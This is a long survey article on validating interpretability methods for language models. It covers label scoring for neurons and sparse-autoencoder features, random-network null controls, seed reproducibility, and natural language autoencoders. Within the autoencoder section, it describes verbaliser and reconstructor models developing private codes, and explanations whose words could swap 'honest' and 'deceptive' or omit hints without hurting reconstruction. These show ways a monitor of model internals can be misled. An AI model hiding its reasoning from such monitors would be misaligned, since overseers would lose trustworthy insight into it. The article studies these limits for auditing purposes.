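In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They took each label to mean that the neuron fires on every text that refers to the concept and on no others. They focused on the 0.6 per cent of neurons whose labels GPT-4 itself had scored highest, or about 1,800 of the 300,000. Even for these, precision was 0.64, so the neurons failed to fire in more than a third of the cases where the labels predicted they would.

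Part of the shortfall may come from selecting the highest-scoring labels. Among 300,000 labels, some will score well partly because the test passages happened to suit them. Those labels are more likely to reach the top 0.6 per cent, and they would tend to do worse on a second test. The experiment also used a 2023 explainer on individual neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things, so newer labels for SAE features may be more accurate. The experiment still shows that a label needs a separate test, even when the model that wrote it gives it a high score.

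Unseen passages may also be too similar to the ones the explainer saw. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT in each of several datasets. A neuron's top sentences from one dataset often seemed to share a simple meaning, but its top sentences from another could suggest a different meaning. The same happened with directions that combined several neurons.

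"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion partly to the narrow range of English sentences in each dataset. For example, among questions from one website, the sentences furthest along some direction might all be about money because nothing else in the collection lies further along it. If a researcher set aside half of those questions for testing, the label "money" would still work on them. The researcher would have to test it on other kinds of text, such as novels or news reports, to find out that it was wrong.

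### Scores compared with human judgement

Kim and colleagues studied an SAE with 16,384 features, trained on a late layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B. Three language models each supplied a label for every feature. One of them, Llama 3.1 70B, gave each label a detection score and a fuzzing score. Each label also had an embedding score, so each feature had nine scores. Three interpretability researchers spent about two hours each judging a selection of features, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest.

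For all three experts, about half of the features counted as well explained, and 43 to 46 per cent counted as having no coherent pattern. These totals are rough because the classifier made most of the judgements and was much less accurate than the experts.

To test whether the scores alone would have been enough, one of the paper's authors spent about eight hours rejudging 233 of the features with help from Claude Opus 4.8. An automatic rule based on standard thresholds identified only 10 per cent of the features this review found incoherent, and passed 58 per cent of them as well explained. The experts' results identified 67 to 87 per cent of the incoherent features. But the experts were stricter in general, recognising only 55 to 75 per cent of the features the review considered well explained, compared with 84 per cent for the automatic rule.

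The rule may not have been a fair test of the scores. It passed features with an average score above 0.35, but guessing would give about 0.5 on each score. A stricter threshold might have rejected more of the incoherent features. The review was also one person's judgement, and many of the 233 features were in the sample because they were hard to classify. Incoherent features could plausibly still get good scores. A jumble of legal notices, medical reports and product manuals has no single subject, but the label "formal writing" could distinguish it from most random text. Lamsiyah and colleagues also cite experiments in which some networks with random weights scored about as well as trained ones.

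Two of the three experts largely ignored the scores. The third checked them when deciding whether a feature was well explained but never changed a verdict because of them. That expert also read the labels before the passages, and later changed three verdicts to "well explained". For one feature, the suggested label was "missing". The expert found few matches at first, but on a second look saw the idea in phrases such as "citation omitted". The label may well have been right, but someone determined to find "missing" in the passages could count many kinds of phrases as matches.

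Kim and colleagues recommend looking at the evidence before the suggested label, which would reduce this bias. One expert wanted to type in new sentences and see whether the feature fired. That would have let the expert test a label on hard negatives, not just on a fixed set of examples.

### Putting a whole activation into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an entire activation in a few short paragraphs rather than labelling features one at a time. Each description applies to a single point in a text, so there are no later firings for it to predict. A second model checks the description by trying to rebuild the activation from it.

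Training an NLA takes several steps:

1. The researchers make two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes an explanation. The second, the reconstructor, reads the explanation and produces an activation.
2. Without further training, the verbaliser writes nonsense. The researchers therefore ask Claude to read snippets of text and write down what a model might be thinking at the end of each one.
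3. They train the verbaliser to produce these guesses from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses.
4. They then train the two together, rewarding the verbaliser when the reconstructor gets close to the original activation. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from moving too far from its earlier writing style, which helps keep the explanations readable.

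The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation, and E is an average over many activations. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The NLAs for three Claude models started at about 0.3 to 0.4 after step 3 and finished at 0.6 to 0.8.

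The explanations have led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA's explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, as though the model had classed the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Like Blegen's tablet, the training data could have shown that the explanation was wrong.

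Many statements in NLA explanations are false. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a specific source that the text never mentioned. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study published on the Alignment Forum, the Opus 4.6 NLA was accurate in 64 per cent of its statements about a text's theme, 28 per cent of those about people or other named things, and 24 per cent of those about details. Statements that recur at several neighbouring points in the text are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the explanations for their themes and checking any conclusion by another method.

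These accuracy rates cover only statements about the text, such as its theme, which anyone can check by reading it. Statements such as "the model suspects a test" can't be checked this way and may be right less often.

### Can a text identify an activation without explaining it?

Šekrst and Geld illustrate their objection to NLAs with a two-part explanation. The first part links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the second describes the model as choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, replacing the second with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class would leave the reconstruction just as good.

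Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested part of this by deleting individual statements from explanations. On average, deleting a true statement damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so the quality of the reconstruction depends partly on truth. But deleting a false statement on the right subject did more damage than deleting an irrelevant one, so such false statements can evidently still help the reconstructor. The effects also varied too much to show whether any particular statement was true, and all the statements were about the text, not the model's reasons.

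Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can show whether the explanations are accurate. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "honest" and "deceptive" in every explanation, and the reconstructor swapped them back. The reconstruction score would stay the same, but the explanations would mislead readers wherever either word appeared. Such a swap is unlikely when training starts from Claude's English and penalises changes in style.

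*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tried something close to this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers trained one NLA in the usual way and another from explanations that Claude had been told to make false. After training, Claude judged the statements that each NLA made about 1,000 new texts:

| Starting explanations | FVE at the end | Statements judged plausible |
| --- | --- | --- |
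| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 7.6 per cent |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7 per cent |

The second NLA made about a tenth as many plausible statements but reconstructed activations almost as well. One likely reason is that even the false explanations usually quoted the last words of the text correctly. When the researchers trained an NLA on only the final paragraph of Claude's explanations, which concerns the last word, it reached an FVE of 0.67. Both main NLAs were much less accurate than Anthropic's, so the percentages may not apply to larger models. But the Opus NLA had the lowest FVE of the three, at 0.61, and by far the most accurate statements, which is further evidence that better reconstruction doesn't come with more accurate statements.

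In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed one specific claim at a time in explanations from another Qwen NLA and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. Only about 2 per cent of the 1,517 claims made a detectable difference. The test misses some claims that do matter, so the true figure is probably higher. Paraphrasing the explanations had little effect on the reconstructions, but they became much worse when Dingeto hid the main content words, which suggests that they depend on an explanation's general subject. A simple classifier could recover little specific information from the activations, so the verbaliser may have been inventing details that the activations did not contain.

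Dingeto also studied small artificial systems where the right answers were known. In all five standard training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed a private code, in which false wording helped the reconstructor recover the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes in their Claude NLAs by paraphrasing the explanations and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so they found little sign of such codes.

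### Choosing between a true account and a close rival

Denamganaï designed a test similar to testing feature labels with hard negatives. A language model wrote a short, true account of one aspect of a conversation, such as its topic or the user's request. It then made eight rival accounts by changing one or two claims. Another model had to rank the true account above the rivals, using only the NLA's explanation of an activation near the end of the conversation. The test covered 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B.

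Since the wording of the accounts might give the answer away, Denamganaï repeated each test with an explanation from an unrelated conversation and used the result as a baseline:

gain = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the judge scored 0.56 with the wrong explanation and 0.615 with the right one, the gain would be about 12 per cent, meaning that the explanation had closed only an eighth of the distance to a perfect score. For the main test, the results were:

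| What the judge read | Gain for Qwen | Gain for Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The NLA's explanation | 12 per cent | about 25 per cent |
| The conversation itself | 92 to 100 per cent | 92 to 100 per cent |

When the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, gains for Qwen rose to between 58 and 74 per cent. The explanations were therefore fairly good at showing which conversation an activation came from but poor at separating a true account from a similar false one, as one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument. Some of the failure may be due to details missing from the activation, as in Dingeto's experiment. Both models are also far smaller than the ones Anthropic audits.

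NLA explanations can still contain information that is hard to get in other ways. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. They phrased the request in 32 ways, and for almost all of them Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text. The explanations revealed information that was in Qwen's activations but that Qwen didn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the advantage of using explanations may disappear with more capable models.

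Bazzani and Mossing also found that better reconstruction doesn't always make explanations more useful. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 steps of training. After that, the explanations became less informative about historical period and about how the model had solved mathematical problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. In a separate experiment, they rewarded true statements and penalized false ones. A little of this training made the explanations more accurate, but more of it made them vague and full of hedges. A vague explanation is less likely to be false but also rules out less, just as "events" is a safer but less specific label than "cancelled events".

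In the test closest to a real audit, a judge tried to infer from the NLA's explanation why a model had given a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. They reran the last question without the mark to find out whether the mark had caused the mistake. Neither longer training nor changes to the NLA's design changed the judge's accuracy much, and Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

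In a similar experiment by Denamganaï on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, the NLA explanations left out information that the activation contained about why the model gave its answer. A simple classifier could detect from the activation whether a hint had caused the answer, but the explanations never mentioned the hint.

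## Would the same method find meaning where there is none?

If a method reports success in a null control, where there is nothing to find, its other successes are weaker evidence. Suppose a labelling method gives high scores to 90 per cent of the features from a trained network and 10 per cent of those from a network that has learned nothing. A high score is then nine times as likely for a feature from the trained network, so it is fairly good evidence of learning. If the second figure were 88 per cent, a high score would be almost no evidence of learning.

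Young applied the same idea to decipherments with a parlour game using Linear B, and Vonk did so with a Huastecan reading of the Isthmian texts. The idea is much easier to apply to a neural network, because a researcher can set its weights to random numbers and rerun the whole procedure.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem, and uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

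The salmon result came from multiple testing. The researchers tested many small regions of the brain and, to make their point, did not correct for the number of tests. A test at the 5 per cent level passes a meaningless feature one time in twenty, so 10,000 meaningless features would yield about 500 apparent successes. If 200 of the 10,000 features did track sentiment, and the test caught 80 per cent of them, it would pass 160 real features and 490 meaningless ones, so about three quarters of the apparent successes would still be false.

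The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 10,000 features would then need a result that chance produces only once in 200,000 tries. This makes even one false success unlikely, but it also rejects many features with a real but weak connection to sentiment. Researchers who can tolerate some mistakes often instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of their discoveries that are false.

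### Testing features against fake copies

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled the false discovery rate for SAE features with a method called knockoffs. The task was to find features that carry information about whether a film review is positive or negative. The method has four steps:

1. For each feature, generate a knockoff, a set of artificial values that correlate with the other features as the original's values do. Nothing about the reviews' verdicts goes into making it.
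2. Train one classifier to predict the verdicts from the originals and the knockoffs together.
3. For each feature, compute W = |β| − |β̃|, where β is the weight the classifier gives the original and β̃ is the weight it gives the knockoff.
4. Find the smallest threshold t that satisfies the condition below, and keep every feature with W of at least t.

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

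q is the highest false discovery rate the researcher will accept. The condition works because a meaningless feature and its knockoff are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features far below zero is therefore an estimate of how many meaningless ones are equally far above it. Suppose q is 0.1. If 9 features have W below −0.2 and 80 have W above 0.2, the ratio is 10/80, or 0.125, which is too high. If 4 are below −0.3 and 60 are above 0.3, it is 5/60, or 0.083, and the researcher can keep those 60.

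Enkhbayar applied this procedure to the 512 most active of 32,768 features in an SAE for Pythia-70M, a small open language model, using 4,096 sentences from reviews. With the false discovery rate limited to 10 per cent (q = 0.1), 129 of the 512 features passed, or 25 per cent. If the rate were exactly at that limit, about 13 of the 129 would be false discoveries.

The test doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75 per cent are noise or spurious correlations. A feature can fail because its connection with sentiment is weak or because another feature carries the same information. A feature for French place names would also fail, but it could still be meaningful. The 10 per cent limit is also less certain than it sounds, because Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a bell-curve approximation. SAE features fit that approximation poorly, since they are often exactly zero and never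 negative.

### What a random network still contains

Knockoffs protect against luck, but a network with random weights can carry real information about sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with BERT. The experiment trained a probe to recognise positive and negative film reviews from the activations at each layer. It then did the same on 100 copies of BERT with freshly randomised weights and computed

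p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

B is the number of random copies, here 100, and k is the number of those copies on which the probe did at least as well as on the trained network. If the probe did better on the trained network than on every copy, k is 0 and p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If it did at least as well on 20 of the copies, k is 20 and p is 21/101, or about 0.21.

The probes did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. This is probably because a random network still gives the word "dreadful" the same starting vector wherever it appears. A trace of the word survives in the activations, and the probe can learn to associate that trace with bad reviews. When identifying parts of speech, probes did significantly better on the trained network than on the random copies only in the middle layers.

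This result undermines the claim that an accurate probe shows what a network has learned to compute. But it doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

### Labels for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, put the whole labelling procedure through a similar test. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

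| Version | What differs from the trained model |
| --- | --- |
| Trained | Nothing |
| Random layers | Random weights everywhere except in the word vectors at the input and output |
| Fully random | Random weights everywhere, with the same average and spread as the trained ones |
| Step 0 | The weights the model had before training began |
| Noise control | Trained weights, but each word gets a new random vector every time it appears |

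Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, then used the labels in the fuzzing test. In the largest model, scores for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The scoring therefore rejects some labels, but it fails to separate a trained network from a random one in which each word still has a consistent vector.

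Features from random networks show how the method can find meaning where there is none. One fired on the word "trainers", whether the passage was about tennis coaches, medical training equipment or running shoes. Another fired on "small", and the explainer labelled it as adjectives describing size or things described by their size. That label was too broad, because in a top passage that mentioned both large dogs and small dogs, the feature fired only on "small". Random passages would seldom expose this error.

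Simple algebra explains why random layers leave so much intact. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, a sum of a few directions from a dictionary D. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active, so an SAE can still find them. Real layers also contain non-linear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a random network with such a step could make its inputs even easier to represent sparsely, but they did not determine which effect matters more in Pythia.

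Their result is a reason not to infer learned computation from a high average score. An individual label may still correctly describe when its feature fires, even in a random network. For example, "the word *small*" would be an excellent label for a feature that fires on that word.

The average also hides a difference between the networks. To measure how far a feature depends on a single word, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of its firing:

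H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t (a word or part of a word) in its top passages. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight has 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, and features that fired on many different tokens tended to have poor labels. Only the trained network had features that fired on a wide range of tokens and were still well explained by their labels. Those features are the best candidates for something learned, and a researcher can identify them by reporting entropy alongside the score.

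Model size also matters. In the smallest models, the random versions scored clearly worse than the trained ones, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that the scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that in ordinary language, unlike chess, many meaningful units are individual words that appear only occasionally, so these units are already present in the input and a random network passes them on.

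### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that randomising the network and randomising the SAE test different sources of apparent meaning. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the second. They kept the trained language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and built SAEs that could learn only in part:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions in the dictionary are random and never change, but the SAE learns when each feature fires.
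- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction may move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the pattern each feature responds to is random, and the SAE learns only the threshold for firing and the directions.

These are the results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma:

| SAE | Variance explained | Detecting a concept from one feature | Editing a fact |
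| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also tested each feature's label on 100 passages, half of which made the feature fire. Labels from the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on average, and those from the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88. The researchers conclude that scores like these are not enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

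The headline comparison slightly favours the random versions because it uses the best one for each measure. The frozen decoder came close to the trained SAE at detecting concepts but not at editing facts. Guessing would score 0.50 at detection, so the soft-frozen SAE, at 0.66, lost more than a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage over chance. Across all the models and layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for detection and 20 of 30 for editing, far more than the one or two expected by chance at the 5 per cent level.

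The editing score averages two results: whether the edit changed the intended fact, such as which country Paris is in, and whether it left other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, or 0.5 overall. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained ones. None of them edited much successfully, so their similar scores are weak evidence that random SAEs are as good as trained ones.

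The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction equal to 0.8 times its random starting direction plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction satisfies the rule, and its cosine similarity with the perpendicular direction is 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The SAE can therefore still learn a lot. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.3, and the detection and editing scores fell only slightly, to 0.64 and 0.68.

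The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for labels, since a label describes when a feature fires. Only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7, so here training the SAE made a large difference. Even this baseline captures some meaning, because its random patterns pick up whatever the trained language model has put into its activations. The experiments undermine the claim that good scores show an SAE has found the network's own units. Korznikov and colleagues present them as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

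### A test that rejects every null

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines what it means for a candidate to pass an acceptance test. In one example from physics, a simplified model of a system should predict its own future. A model that replaces every state with zero meets this requirement perfectly without describing anything about the system. It passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems and failed on the other five only because of numerical errors. A second test, which checked whether the simplified model preserved measurable quantities from the original, rejected it every time.

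With SAEs, the paper found the opposite problem, a test that rejected every null and still accepted many doubtful features. It trained SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and gave each feature a one-token "concept", the next token that became most unusually common when the feature fired:

enrichment = P(token | feature fires) / P(token)

If "Monday" is the next token at 1 position in 1,000 overall, but at 1 in 100 where the feature fires, its enrichment is 10. A feature passed if its enrichment was above 4. The paper tried this on four kinds of null for each SAE:

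- a random direction;
- the direction of the most enriched feature, with its coordinates shuffled;
- the same direction, unshuffled, with random noise added;
- the feature that fired least often without being completely silent.

All 16 nulls failed, with enrichment of 1.2 or less. Between 605 and 1,453 real features in each SAE passed.

The nulls were easy to reject and, by the paper's own account, test little. Enrichment cannot exceed one divided by the share of positions where a feature fires. The first three nulls fired wherever the activation pointed even slightly in their direction. If that was about half of all positions, their enrichment could not have exceeded about 2, whatever they represented. A better null would fire as rarely as a real feature does.

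To find out whether accepted features did what their concepts suggested, the researchers took the 150 most enriched from each SAE and removed each one's contribution from the model's activations. If the feature really served its concept, the model should get worse at predicting that token in particular. They measured this by

S = (ΔL₁ − ΔL₂) / SE

ΔL₁ is the increase in the model's prediction error where the concept occurs, ΔL₂ is the increase elsewhere, and SE is the standard error of the difference. A feature counted as supported if S was above 1.96 and ΔL₁ was positive. Each feature also had three matched controls, which were features from the same layer that fired about as often and as strongly but had different concepts.

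Of the 600 features, 191 could not be tested because their concepts were too rare in the test text, and 4 because they had no suitable control. Among the remaining 405, the removal test supported 45 per cent of the features and 0.5 per cent of the controls. High enrichment is therefore evidence that a feature affects its concept, but more than half of these features had no support from this test. The first run, before the researchers revised the analysis, gave 46 per cent for features and 7 per cent for controls, so the gap does not depend on the revisions.

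For 118 of the untestable features, the concept was "send", from the name "Townsend". It occurred 140 times in the text used to assign concepts and never in the text used for testing. These features had passed with high enrichment, and every null had failed, even though all 140 occurrences came from one article.

Some of the shortfall could come from the removal test itself. To check its sensitivity, the researchers also removed directions calculated to affect the prediction of each concept, which the test should detect:

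| Model and layer | Enriched features supported | Calculated directions detected | Calculated directions with the wrong effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 55% | 19% |

In the larger model, removing these directions often harmed other predictions more than the intended one, so the check provides little evidence about the test's sensitivity there. In the smaller model, the test detected 90 per cent of the directions overall but supported only 40 per cent of the enriched features. Poor sensitivity could explain most of that difference only if the features had much weaker effects than the calculated directions.

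The researchers also tried switching features on where they were normally silent. This supported 65 per cent of the 405 features, including 100 that removal had not supported. This may mean that some features can promote a concept without being necessary for it, but the researchers ran no matched controls for this test, so it is unclear how often an unrelated feature would do the same. Neither intervention supported 30 per cent of the features.

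## Do independent attempts find the same features and give them the same labels?

A labelling method can pass every null control and still give a different answer each time somebody runs it. Repeating the work independently can expose this. The results might agree on the units, if two dictionaries trained on one network contain the same features, or on the reading, if two explainers describe a feature in the same way. The same feature might also turn up in two different networks. One kind of agreement doesn't guarantee the others. For example, scholars had largely settled the sign list of Linear B before any of them could read the script.

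### Two dictionaries for one network

A setting called the seed determines the random numbers from which an SAE's training starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, asked how much the seed affects what an SAE finds. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed.

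The features of an SAE come in no particular order, so features from different SAEs can't be matched by number. Paulo and Belrose instead paired them one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Each feature has two directions, one that the encoder uses to detect it and one in the dictionary, so Paulo and Belrose did the pairing once with each. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

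Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For a larger SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained on the smaller model, about 35 per cent of the features in each still appeared in none of the others.

Luck can't explain the matches, because two random directions in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04. But a threshold of 0.7 is still fairly lenient, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees, and two features that far apart may fire on noticeably different passages.

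The features without a match were not all junk. These pairs, which Paulo and Belrose picked as illustrations, show how well some of them scored on the detection test:

| Similarity | Label in the first SAE | Score | Label of its partner in the second | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations | 0.87 | Characters inside a longer word, often not English | 0.56 |
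| 0.75 | Percent signs after numbers | 0.95 | Percentage symbols | 0.97 |
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" | 0.94 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" | 0.99 |

The average label scored 0.72. Shared features had better labels on average, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a second run would find a similar feature. The label about Supreme Court citations scored much higher than average, yet the second SAE had no close match for its feature.

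*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should treat consistency across runs as a goal and measure it routinely. Its measure pairs the features of two dictionaries and averages the similarity of the pairs. With a suitable SAE design, the average reached 0.80 on a language model, and more consistent features also tended to have labels closer in meaning. This average is hard to compare with Paulo and Belrose's percentages, which count the features above a similarity threshold. If every pair had a similarity of 0.8, all the features would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7. The average would also be about 0.8 if 36 per cent of the pairs matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.69, but then only 36 per cent would count.

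The number of signs in Linear B gave decipherers a clue to the type of script. The number of features in an SAE provides no such information about the network, because the researcher chooses it before training. That choice does affect how much independent attempts agree, since Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries had less in common.

### Lions and the letter L

A larger dictionary may split one feature of a smaller dictionary into several, and absorption can leave gaps in general features. Paulo and Belrose cite an example from Chanin and colleagues in which a feature for words that begin with L may not activate on "lion" if another feature activates on that word.

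The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the activation for "lion" has two parts at right angles, each of length one, with one representing the initial L and the other representing lions. The natural encoding uses a feature for each part, and both fire at strength 1. But an SAE can also learn a "lion" direction halfway between the two parts, which rebuilds the activation exactly at strength 1.41 without the L feature. The penalty is then lower whether it counts the active features (one instead of two) or adds up their strengths (1.41 instead of 2).

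But absorption probably isn't the main reason that different seeds give different features. Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of absorption in their SAEs, though researchers had mostly used the available test for it on another part of the network.

A canonical dictionary would be one that every sound method arrived at, with no feature missing and none that could be broken down further. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs don't produce one. As *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument, the features change with dictionary size, and researchers can merge features from different dictionaries. A second SAE trained on the directions of the first can also split them into more specific pieces. For instance, it might split a Napoleon feature into France, soldiers and famous people. "Napoleon" would still describe the original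 feature correctly, but no fact about the network would make it the right place to stop dividing.

### Which features come back

Comparing two seeds shows only whether a feature reappeared once. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated, for each feature in one of them, the probability that a new run would contain a match:

p = (number of other SAEs with a matching feature) / 95

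The features' average reappearance rate, p, was about 0.75. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if p was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05.

The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the labels for unstable features and 11 per cent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 and 32 per cent. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88 per cent accuracy. Removing stable features also worsened the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely they fire.

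Unstable features are not simply noise, though. As a group, they occupy roughly the same region of the activation space in every run, but each run divides the region differently. A small example shows how this can happen. One SAE might have four features that each point along one of four numbers. Another might have these four:

| | Number 1 | Number 2 | Number 3 | Number 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
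| Feature A | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Feature B | ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| Feature C | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ |
| Feature D | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |

Both sets span the same four-dimensional region, but no feature in one has a similarity above 0.5 with any feature in the other, so none would count as shared. It might be possible to say what the whole region is about, but a label for any single direction in it would describe something that arose by chance from the random seed.

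Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the most important features in several models tended not to be reproducible. They measured a feature's importance by how much removing it worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, a much higher share than among features chosen at random.

The cause was a handful of enormous values that many language models produce at certain positions in a text. In the middle layers of the models Delisle and Tan tested, these values put between 70 and 99.9 per cent of all the variation in the activations along a single direction. Suppose that direction is the first of two numbers, and an SAE has to rebuild the activation (10, 0). It could do so perfectly in any of these ways:

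| Directions used | Strength of each | Sum of strengths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 10 | 10 |
| (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) | 8.33 | 16.7 |

Many current SAEs limit how many features may fire, often to 64, without penalising their strength. This training doesn't favour any one of these solutions, so the one an SAE learns depends on the random seed. The pairs also look more important than they are, because removing one direction leaves the other with nothing to cancel it. In the last pair, this leaves (5, −6.7) or (5, 6.7), which adds a large false value to the second number. In four models, Delisle and Tan reproduced at least 88 per cent of the damage by disrupting this cancellation alone.

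Adding a penalty on strength raised the share of GPT-2's top 50 features that reappeared in another run from 6 to 95 per cent. Removing the dominant direction before training had a similar effect across the affected models. Neither change shows that an SAE finds the network's own units, and even with the direction removed, only 44 to 68 per cent of all features reappeared. The finding still matters for choosing which features to label, because researchers often start with the ones that affect the output most, and in these models those were mostly products of the random seed.

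### Neurons as a ready-made sign list

Neurons are parts of the network itself, so anyone who studies the same network will find the same neurons, whereas the features an SAE finds can vary with its random seed. Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated meanings, but in 2026 several groups questioned that judgement.

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features on grammar. Llama 3.1 8B had to continue phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" or "has". The researchers looked for a small set of neurons that could make the choice while every other neuron stayed at its average value. They scored each set by

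faithfulness = (m(set) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

m is the model's preference for the correct verb over the incorrect one. If the preference is 4 with the whole network working, 0 with every neuron at its average and 3.8 with only the chosen set working, faithfulness is 0.95. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score, and SAE features needed about as many. Neurons had done worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers had measured a layer's output, in which the neurons are already mixed together. Measuring the neurons directly made the sets about a hundred times smaller.

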